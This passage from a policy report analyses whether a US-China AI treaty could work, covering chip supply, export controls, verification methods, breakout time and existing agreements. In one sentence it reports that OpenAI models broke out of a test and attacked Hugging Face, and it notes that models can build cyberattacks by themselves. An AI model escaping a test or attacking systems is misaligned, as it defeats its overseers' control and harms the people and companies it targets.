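| All Huawei 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 690,000 | 110 |
| Chips rented abroad, 2026 | 1 million | 160 |

The last column gives upper limits, because companies need most of their chips to serve customers and try out ideas, and Huawei's chips may fall further below their rated speed than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of an H100, rather than the 76% that the rated speeds suggest. But even if Chinese companies devoted only a tenth of the 910Cs to large training runs, they could finish about ten runs a year.

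### The rule on overseas data centres

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses intended to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually releases major models six months apart and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Data centre operators in Asia were soon asking American companies whether they would replace Chinese customers.

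Zhipu, the Chinese company that calls itself Z.ai abroad, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said American companies had also delayed it by getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the planned size, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. If that claim is right, the shortage of computing power slowed the company but also pushed it to become more efficient.

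Moonshot's expectation is the nearest thing to a direct estimate of what a tighter embargo would do, though it is a company's guess about something that has not fully happened. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind today, and each release brings the same progress as before but takes twice as long. If American companies keep going, Moonshot will be nine months behind after a year. If they stop, it will catch up in six months rather than three. A tighter embargo would therefore be very useful for winning a race, but would let American companies halt for only three more months before Moonshot caught up.

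### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of how far behind China is depend on what they measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the estimate depends partly on the date of measurement.

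The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity tests and finds that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

| Measured by | Ability tested | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
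| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8–10 months |

The May figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The difference between public and private test results in *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public scores overstate open-weight models' abilities. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, but cannot do either with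 questions that testers keep private.

These measurements probably understate the American lead because they leave out unreleased models. Raschka says that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos, build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic must have had Mythos for some time before announcing it, so the true gap was more than five months. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, but they have less computing power to get far ahead of the models they release.

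A three-month gap is also weak evidence of how China would do alone, because its companies have been following American ones, using rented American chips and, in some cases, training on the answers of American models. Those advantages largely explain how China's models can be only months behind when its chips are years behind. A strict embargo would remove the American chips, and a halt to frontier development would leave no new American models to distil. Chinese developers would then have to make their own discoveries with their own hardware, and nobody has measured how fast they could do that.

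### How quickly the chip requirement shrinks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year, while Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes a year on 6,300 H100s, and the table shows how many chips would produce an equally good model later.

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Chips needed if it improves threefold a year |
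|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| 1 | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 175 | 700 |
| 3 | 29 | 233 |
| 4 | 5 | 78 |

At the faster rate, only 29 chips would be needed in three years, and they would cost less than $1 million. Export controls could not reliably keep so few chips out of China or any other country. During the fourth year, the number needed would fall below 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep together without monitoring.

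The requirement may not shrink this fast. Past efficiency gains may not carry over to small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that many of the improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, a smuggler would need much more than the smallest numbers in the table. Some of the gains may also come from distillation, which requires someone else to have trained a stronger model first. The table also covers only the final training run. Developers usually make many trial runs first, and they need more chips to run the finished model for large numbers of users.

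Research into more efficient methods also takes computing power. A country with 29 chips could use an efficient method that others had published, but would struggle to discover one. If a treaty stopped frontier research in most of the world, efficiency might improve much more slowly than it does now, but it might improve faster if AI systems took over more of the research.

The table describes a model as good as today's, and today's models have not caused a catastrophe. A dangerous system may need far more computing power. If training one took 10²⁸ operations with current methods, it would require 630,000 H100s for a year. That is nearly the combined power of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March, so China could not spare it now. If methods became six times as efficient each year, after three years the same training would require about 2,900 H100s, which China could spare easily.

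The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips for this reason. At the sixfold rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model while staying under the draft's 10²⁴ ceiling in about two and a half years. But a treaty's research limits bind only the countries that join it. Export controls can keep machines out of China, but they can't stop Chinese researchers from devising a better training method, using it at once and publishing it. Efficiency gains are therefore a better argument for including China than chip smuggling is, since suppliers could at least try to stop smuggling without China's help.

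### Whether controls buy years or fail

The Council on Foreign Relations wants to keep the controls because it believes Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia while they last. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, citing widespread smuggling, more efficient algorithms and DeepSeek. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

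DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than it seems that China could advance without the controlled chips. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first American export rules. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China a year later. DeepSeek's success shows that the first rules were loose and that good engineers can do a lot with a modest number of chips, but it doesn't show what they could do with Chinese chips alone.

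Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to keep the existing controls and add others, including compute thresholds, limits on what people can ask models to do and checks on who rents computing power, because a rival would find it much harder to evade all of them at once. Since that proposal in April, the November rule has added a control on renting, and American companies have made distillation harder. Zhipu's delay, which the newspaper's source attributed partly to the safeguards against distillation, is early evidence that further controls can slow Chinese developers more than chip controls alone. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the combination as a sudden threat to the methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

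If the controls do delay China by years, a coalition could start without it and have until about 2030 before Chinese factories made much difference. But the coalition would need members beyond the chip suppliers. Chatham House names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged routes for smuggled chips, and countries that host rented data centres would also have to enforce the limits.

The years of delay gained by controlling these resources would be useful only against systems well beyond today's. China already has enough chips for training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so a coalition that thought such runs were dangerous would need Beijing's agreement from the start.

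If Chatham House is right that each control eventually fails, excluding China can work only temporarily, whatever the threshold. Once the controls failed, only the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from using their own chips and algorithms, so a coalition would have to bring it into the rules before then. The H200 episode suggests that offering foreign chips would not be enough to persuade it to join.

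## Whether each side could check that the other complies

Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is almost impossible when the other government is hostile. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think the United States and China could already verify each other's compliance and lack only the will to do it. They disagree partly because they are considering different limits. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but they would struggle to learn whether a dozen researchers are working on a forbidden algorithm.

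Verifying compliance with binding rules would require knowing where AI chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone is continuing banned research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. The methods that work today mostly rely on letting inspectors into facilities, so they also expose the most secrets.

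| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now | Suppliers' output and customers |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Usable now for large sites | Little from satellites, more from electricity data |
| Location signals from chips | Whether a chip has left its declared area | Demonstrated | A chip's rough location |
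| Inspection of declared sites | How many chips are there and whether they are running | Usable now | Equipment, layout and capacity |
| Devices attached to chips and cables | What declared chips are computing | A few years away | Models and data, unless the design protects them |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip performs | Probably not before the 2030s | Little, if the design works |
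| Interviews and whistleblowers | Banned research and hidden sites | Usable now, but of unknown reliability | Whatever the staff know |
| Intelligence collection | Potentially any violation | In use | Whatever the agencies can get |

### Finding the chips

Only a few firms make advanced chips, so checks on compliance would naturally start with their records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even about 10,000 of those, if they matched H100s, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

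New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors can record them at the factory. In China, this would mean admitting inspectors to SMIC's plants and opening Huawei's sales records, since Western suppliers' records don't cover chips that China makes for itself.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They think investigators could find most data centres of that size if nobody had tried to hide them, but they do not rule out that a government could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

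If a country shares its electricity records, they could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing time. In a sample of 796 larger commercial buildings, only six drew power as steadily as an AI cluster. Inspectors would have to visit sites where the data left doubt. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would make roughly as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors, who make about 30,000 a year.

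Analyzing power grid records looks promising for domestic enforcement. It helps much less between rivals, because China would have to give foreigners detailed records of its grid, or the United States would have to trust China's own analysis.

The time a chip takes to answer a coded signal can also show roughly where it is, as in Belfield's proposal. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s.

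Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which could require such signals from exported chips. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says the company's staff told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose audits instead, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that it provides for periodic visits rather than surprise ones.

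### Checking what the chips are doing

A complete shutdown is the simplest rule to verify, because an inspector can confirm that a data centre is off by checking its power supply, and cameras can monitor it afterwards. If a treaty let chips keep running existing AI models, inspectors would need to distinguish that work from training new ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour restricting the cables that connect AI chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They would need access to the building but not to the company's code, so this check would reveal less information than most others.

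Otherwise, a data centre's operator would have to declare how its computing time was used, let inspectors check a sample, and try to show that too little time was left for a forbidden run. The difficulty depends heavily on the limit. A site with 10,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take 63% of that capacity, so inspectors could rule it out by confirming how the site had spent two-fifths of its time. A secret run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would take only 0.6%, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's work.

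Current tools for checking compliance are limited. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise what they are running.

Better tools would record the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator declared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) concludes that members could verify rules on data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Members would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results. One recent design for such hardware, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is still a schematic.

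Meters inside the chips could be more exact, but they will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began now, the meters would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that a determined state could get around both built-in and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

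One reason to wait for these tools is that they could protect secrets. Lawfare describes techniques that let a country run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result without showing the data. China could, for example, prove that a run had stayed below the ceiling without revealing the model.

Even a report that gives only a narrow answer may reveal more than it seems to. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a long series of such reports could show how often a company runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Rivals would also keep the reports and analyse them later with better AI. He fears a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions create doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. Better monitoring technology could make this worse because it also makes spying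 more effective.

### Checking whether research continues

Research leaves fewer traces than training does. Choussat and Khoja would deal with this by stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could question employees and read internal messages, work logs and code, but not change them. Most AI companies already keep detailed records of their experiments, so Choussat and Khoja think the inspections would need no new technology. Inspectors could even check fairly subtle rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves.

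The proposal would expose nearly all of a company's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that foreign governments can steal most of them anyway, because staff change jobs, discuss breakthroughs freely and use software that hackers can break into. They are probably right that security is poor. But an American official who wants to keep the lead over China would see a great difference between risking a leak and having the government hand the secrets over. The proposal suits a government that is already frightened enough to give up the race.

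Inspectors at known companies would also miss research done elsewhere, so a regime would depend heavily on insiders to report it. Suppose 200 people work on a banned project, about as many as DeepSeek credited on its V3 model. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, because the penalty for talking to foreigners is severe, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same whistleblower programme could work well in California and badly in Beijing. Baker and colleagues call such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effect is unclear and depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

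Intelligence agencies would watch for the same things without the other side's permission. Their findings are hard to use in public because presenting evidence may reveal how a government got it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests borrowing a rule from the American and Russian nuclear treaties that bars each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

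### Breakout time

Verification is useful only if it gives the other members time to respond. How much time they have depends on the departing state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to build what the agreement prohibits. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, by American estimates, Iran could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb in two or three months. The deal aimed to lengthen that to at least a year by removing centrifuges and shipping uranium abroad.

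If AI chips were gathered in declared sites, members would know at once if a country expelled the inspectors or turned its chips back on, and would know which buildings to disable. But the country would still have its chips, already installed and connected. The table shows how long training alone would take at two existing data centres if each ran all its chips at half of an H100's rated speed.

| Size of training run (operations) | Horinger, China (81,000 H100-equivalents) | Colossus 2, United States (about 14 times as large) |
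|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10²⁶ | 4 weeks | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 9 months | 3 weeks |
| 10²⁸ | 8 years | 7 months |

Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, either country could break the rule within a day of leaving the agreement. That might not matter much, because the ceiling is deliberately far below what most people consider dangerous. The time members would have to act depends on how much computing a dangerous system would take. If it took 10²⁸ operations, they would have months.

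China might worry about breakout more than the United States does, since a treaty that let both keep their hardware would give China less warning. Members could lengthen breakout time by slowing the connections between chips, storing some chips separately or destroying them. Destruction would be the most effective, since a state would have to make or buy new chips before it could begin a breakout, but it would also end the chips' useful work.

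### Whether closed states cheat and open ones comply

Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence that closed states cheat comes from the Soviet Union and from Germany, which broke the limits the Treaty of Versailles put on its armed forces after the First World War. They write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" on Cold War treaties.

Germany is a poor example of a closed state. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and military aircraft. German officers began secretly training with both in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, when Germany was a parliamentary democracy. Its openness helped expose the violations. A politician denounced the army's Soviet links in parliament in 1926, and the journalist Carl von Ossietzky published evidence of secret military aviation in 1929, though a court later sent him to prison for betraying state secrets.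 The Allies had inspectors in Germany until 1927 and knew about many of the violations. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves write, Germany faced no consequences that would have stopped it, so the treaty failed mainly for lack of enforcement.

The Soviet case is stronger evidence that a country can hide cheating. After joining the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspectors. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This is the most worrying precedent for AI because the programme's scale stayed secret for more than 15 years even though so many people worked on it.

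The Soviet Union also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites found it under construction in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The Soviet Union was a closed state and had cheated on both treaties, but it could not hide a radar the size of a stadium.

The Soviet Union, a closed state, also kept a treaty that it could easily have wanted to break. In 1987 it agreed with the United States that both would destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases and lived beside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled, and Russia apparently cheated afterwards. The United States accused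 Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Inspectors must also be free to search sites that a country has not declared. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. The agency learned how advanced the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, and then won broader rights to search for undeclared work.

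China has accepted IAEA inspections at some of its civil nuclear sites since its agreement with the agency took effect in 1989. As a recognised nuclear power, it chooses which sites to offer, and the agency decides which of those to inspect. This shows that China will accept foreign inspectors and routine reporting. It is weak evidence about whether China would keep a treaty it was tempted to break, because China has military plants for its weapons and so has little reason to cheat at a civil reactor.

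Open states also sometimes do things that may violate a treaty. In the late 1990s the Central Intelligence Agency secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how it worked. American journalists revealed the project in 2001, and experts disagreed about whether it had broken the biological weapons convention. A free press made the project harder to keep secret, but the agency had still decided by itself what the treaty allowed.

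The type of government therefore matters, mostly because it affects how soon others find out. The cases differ even more in what inspectors had to find and whether they were allowed to look. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo stays in place and has one purpose, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI lies between these two. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial plant, like a missile factory, but outsiders can't tell what it is computing. Research on algorithms is harder to see than a fermenter.

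### Who would regulate Chinese companies

Between visits by foreign inspectors, each country would have to police its own companies. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year halt to the most powerful AI. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce the halt, and could shut down training runs, cancel licences and break up companies.

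A study written for a short research sprint to look for weaknesses in the plan gives reasons to doubt that China could have such a regulator, because central government, local government and favoured companies would put pressure on it. The study cites China's failed attempt in the early 2000s to regulate its electricity industry independently. It also reports that Chinese AI regulators now enforce the rules in selective campaigns that follow the priorities of the state and the Party.

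Local officials may also protect companies that bring investment, because they win promotion by attracting it. After China adopted a plan against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved when the central government bypassed them and sent its own inspectors.

The study proposes asking for competence, transparency and outside supervision instead of independence. Its model is China's civil nuclear industry, where national regulators work under Party control but IAEA inspectors also visit. It also suggests giving the central government, and possibly the Party committees inside companies, a larger role in enforcement.

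This is sensible advice for dealing with companies and provinces that cheat against Beijing's wishes. It would not stop cheating that Beijing had ordered, and stronger central control might even make that easier to hide. Only foreign inspectors, intelligence and defectors would help against state-ordered cheating, whatever kind of regulator China had.

American regulators are not fully independent either. An executive order in February 2025 required agencies that Congress had made independent to submit their important rules to the White House for review. A president who wanted an American company to break a treaty could put considerable pressure on the agency responsible. Courts, Congress and the press would make this harder than in China, but Beijing might reasonably ask for its own inspectors.

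### Whether outsiders could inspect American agencies and the military

The United States has let rivals inspect some very secret sites. Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket factory in Utah, and Russian inspectors later visited American nuclear bases.

The United States has been more guarded with international bodies. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, though the convention gives no right to refuse. The law also forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. America's agreement with the IAEA on broader inspections lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. If China copied these exceptions in an AI treaty, Americans would probably call it cheating.

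Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 31 arms control agreements and found that the two sides inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements between two states. Mutual inspection fits American experience better than it fits China's likely preference for an international body.

Inspecting a military data centre is harder than counting warheads. An inspector can count a missile's warheads while they are covered, without learning how they work. To confirm that the Pentagon was not using a cluster to train a forbidden model, the inspector would have to learn something about its actual use, which might be planning for a war with China. Many clusters also serve several customers, so an inspector checking a commercial model could discover intelligence work in the same building.

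Exempting even small military sites would create a loophole, since 63 H100s could reach the draft's ceiling in a year. A better compromise would let inspectors count the chips at military sites and restrict how they are connected, but not see their data. The armed forces could then run existing models in secret but not train large new ones. Both militaries would still have to reveal how much computing power they had and give up some work they consider essential.

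Private data centres raise fewer legal difficulties. The Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches, but Parshall notes that courts protect them less than homes, and that officials can inspect them under administrative warrants. Congress could therefore open most of the American AI industry to inspection.

### Which limits members could check now

The answer depends on how much each limit requires inspectors to find:

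| Limit | Could members check it now? |
|---|---|
| On making and selling advanced chips | Yes, if inspectors can enter every advanced factory, including China's |
| Shutdown of large declared data centres | Yes |
| No runs of 10²⁶ operations at large declared sites | Probably, with inspectors on site |
| No undeclared sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Mostly, but not with certainty if a state hides them |
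| No banned research at known companies | Largely, if the companies open their records |
| No runs above 10²⁴ anywhere | No |
| No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites | Perhaps inside a country that shares its electricity data, but not from abroad |
| No banned research anywhere | No |
| On AI inside weapons | No |

The last of these is difficult even in principle. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because each military would have to let a rival examine the software it planned to use in combat.

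The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its most cautious limits at the levels inspectors are least able to verify. Governments could verify a higher ceiling much sooner, but it would not stay adequate for long. In roughly two and a half to four years, better algorithms could let developers match today's 10²⁶-operation models using fewer than 10²⁴ operations. Better monitoring devices would take about as long to be ready if governments began paying for them now. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

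How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political decision. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. They failed to agree, and later that year signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which they could not reliably tell from earthquakes. An AI agreement could likewise begin by covering chip production and the largest data centres, and leave small training runs and research until inspectors had better tools. But underground testing continued for decades, and both countries used it to develop new weapons.

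## What governments have agreed to so far, and what they exempt

European governments agreed on binding AI rules by exempting defence and national security, much as the 1963 nuclear test ban exempted underground tests. The United States and China have agreed on much less with each other, and none of it limits what either may build.

### The security clauses in Europe's binding rules

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. If the police start using a surveillance system designed for the army, the Act applies to it. The Act also covers a general-purpose model that a company sells to both hospitals and the defence ministry, but not a system that the company builds for the ministry alone.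 The EU had little choice about including the exemption, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

The Act is fairly demanding for large civilian models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, so a Chinese developer with customers there has to comply even without China's agreement. But a developer can avoid the duties by not offering the model there, and crossing the threshold does not require it to stop training.

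The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain and consider banning particular uses, though they do not have to ban any. Each party appoints its own overseers, with no foreign inspectors, and reports to the others within two years of joining.

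| Activity | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| National defence | Outside the treaty | Exempt if the purpose is exclusively military or defence |
| National security | Parties need not apply the treaty, but must respect international law and their democratic institutions | Exempt if the purpose is exclusively national security |
| Research before release | Outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Mostly outside, except for tests in real-world conditions |
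| Private companies | Each party may apply the treaty's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures" | Covered |

The convention's defence clause is weaker evidence of governments' attitudes to AI than it seems. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work, so no treaty it wrote could have covered armies. The national security clause was more of a choice. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council also produced, lets governments restrict some rights for national security, but its court still hears cases about their intelligence services.

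### Who has joined the convention, and why China has not

By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The only one so far is from the EU, which is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

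The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden. Signing does not oblige the country to apply it, and ratification looks unlikely while the White House rejects control by international bodies.

China could not have signed the convention, which is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the other countries that helped write it. Data Phoenix lists 11 of those other countries, including the United States, Japan, Mexico, Argentina and Israel, but not China. Any other country can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force. An invitation requires the unanimous consent of the parties, so a single party could keep China out.

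China has shown little interest in being invited to join the convention. It prefers to make rules through the UN, and the convention's preamble condemns the use of AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship, which Western governments often accuse China of. The convention is an example of starting without China, but it doesn't offer members the chips, market access or computing time that Belfield and O'Keefe would use as incentives.

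### What the exemptions cost

A government could build the most dangerous kind of AI in a defence laboratory without breaking either set of rules. These exemptions matter less now than they might, because private companies build nearly all frontier AI and sell it to the public. They would matter much more if governments started their own large projects, as Scher and colleagues fear they will.

The research exemptions may matter more today, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test. The convention covers testing only if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it is debatable whether a break-in at a software company qualifies.

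Governments do accept some binding limits on their armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons and lets industry keep using the chemicals, which is roughly the opposite of what the European rules do. The exemptions in Europe's AI rules are good evidence that security clauses make rules easier to agree on. They are weaker evidence that a treaty written as arms control would fail, because the European rules grew out of product safety and human rights law, which seldom govern weapons.

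### Declarations on military AI

Governments have dealt with military AI mainly in texts that bind nobody. Three international summits on its responsible use have each produced one:

| Summit | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

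The trend is discouraging, though a change of American president partly explains it. The Hague text called in general terms for the responsible use of military AI. The Seoul text, the blueprint that McBride and Thierer fault China for refusing, was more specific and called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Two months after Seoul, on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Biden met in Lima and affirmed much the same principle, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's objection to the Seoul blueprint was therefore probably not about its sentence on nuclear weapons. China may have disliked other parts of the text, or preferred to settle the matter directly with the United States.

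The Lima statement was the first time the two countries had agreed on a limit for military AI, but it required little of them. American policy already required a human decision, and few leaders would want to hand the choice to a machine. The statement also doesn't cover software that might inform the decision. A president with minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles could depend heavily on an AI's reading of the radar data. Neither country could inspect the other's command system to check for this, and neither offered to allow inspections.

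### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials also used. The visit produced discussion of AI but no rules. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, the sociologist Junmin Wang saw no major breakthroughs in science and technology. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with making the treatment of AI more pragmatic.

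Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thought the discussion of an AI safety protocol was worth watching. She attributed its momentum partly to Anthropic's Mythos model. Beijing first suspected that the model's abilities were American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. It later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. The same worry would give China an equally good reason to build such tools itself.

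### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They held another AI dialogue shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and it was the first within the two countries' economic talks, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the leaders made the dialogue permanent and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

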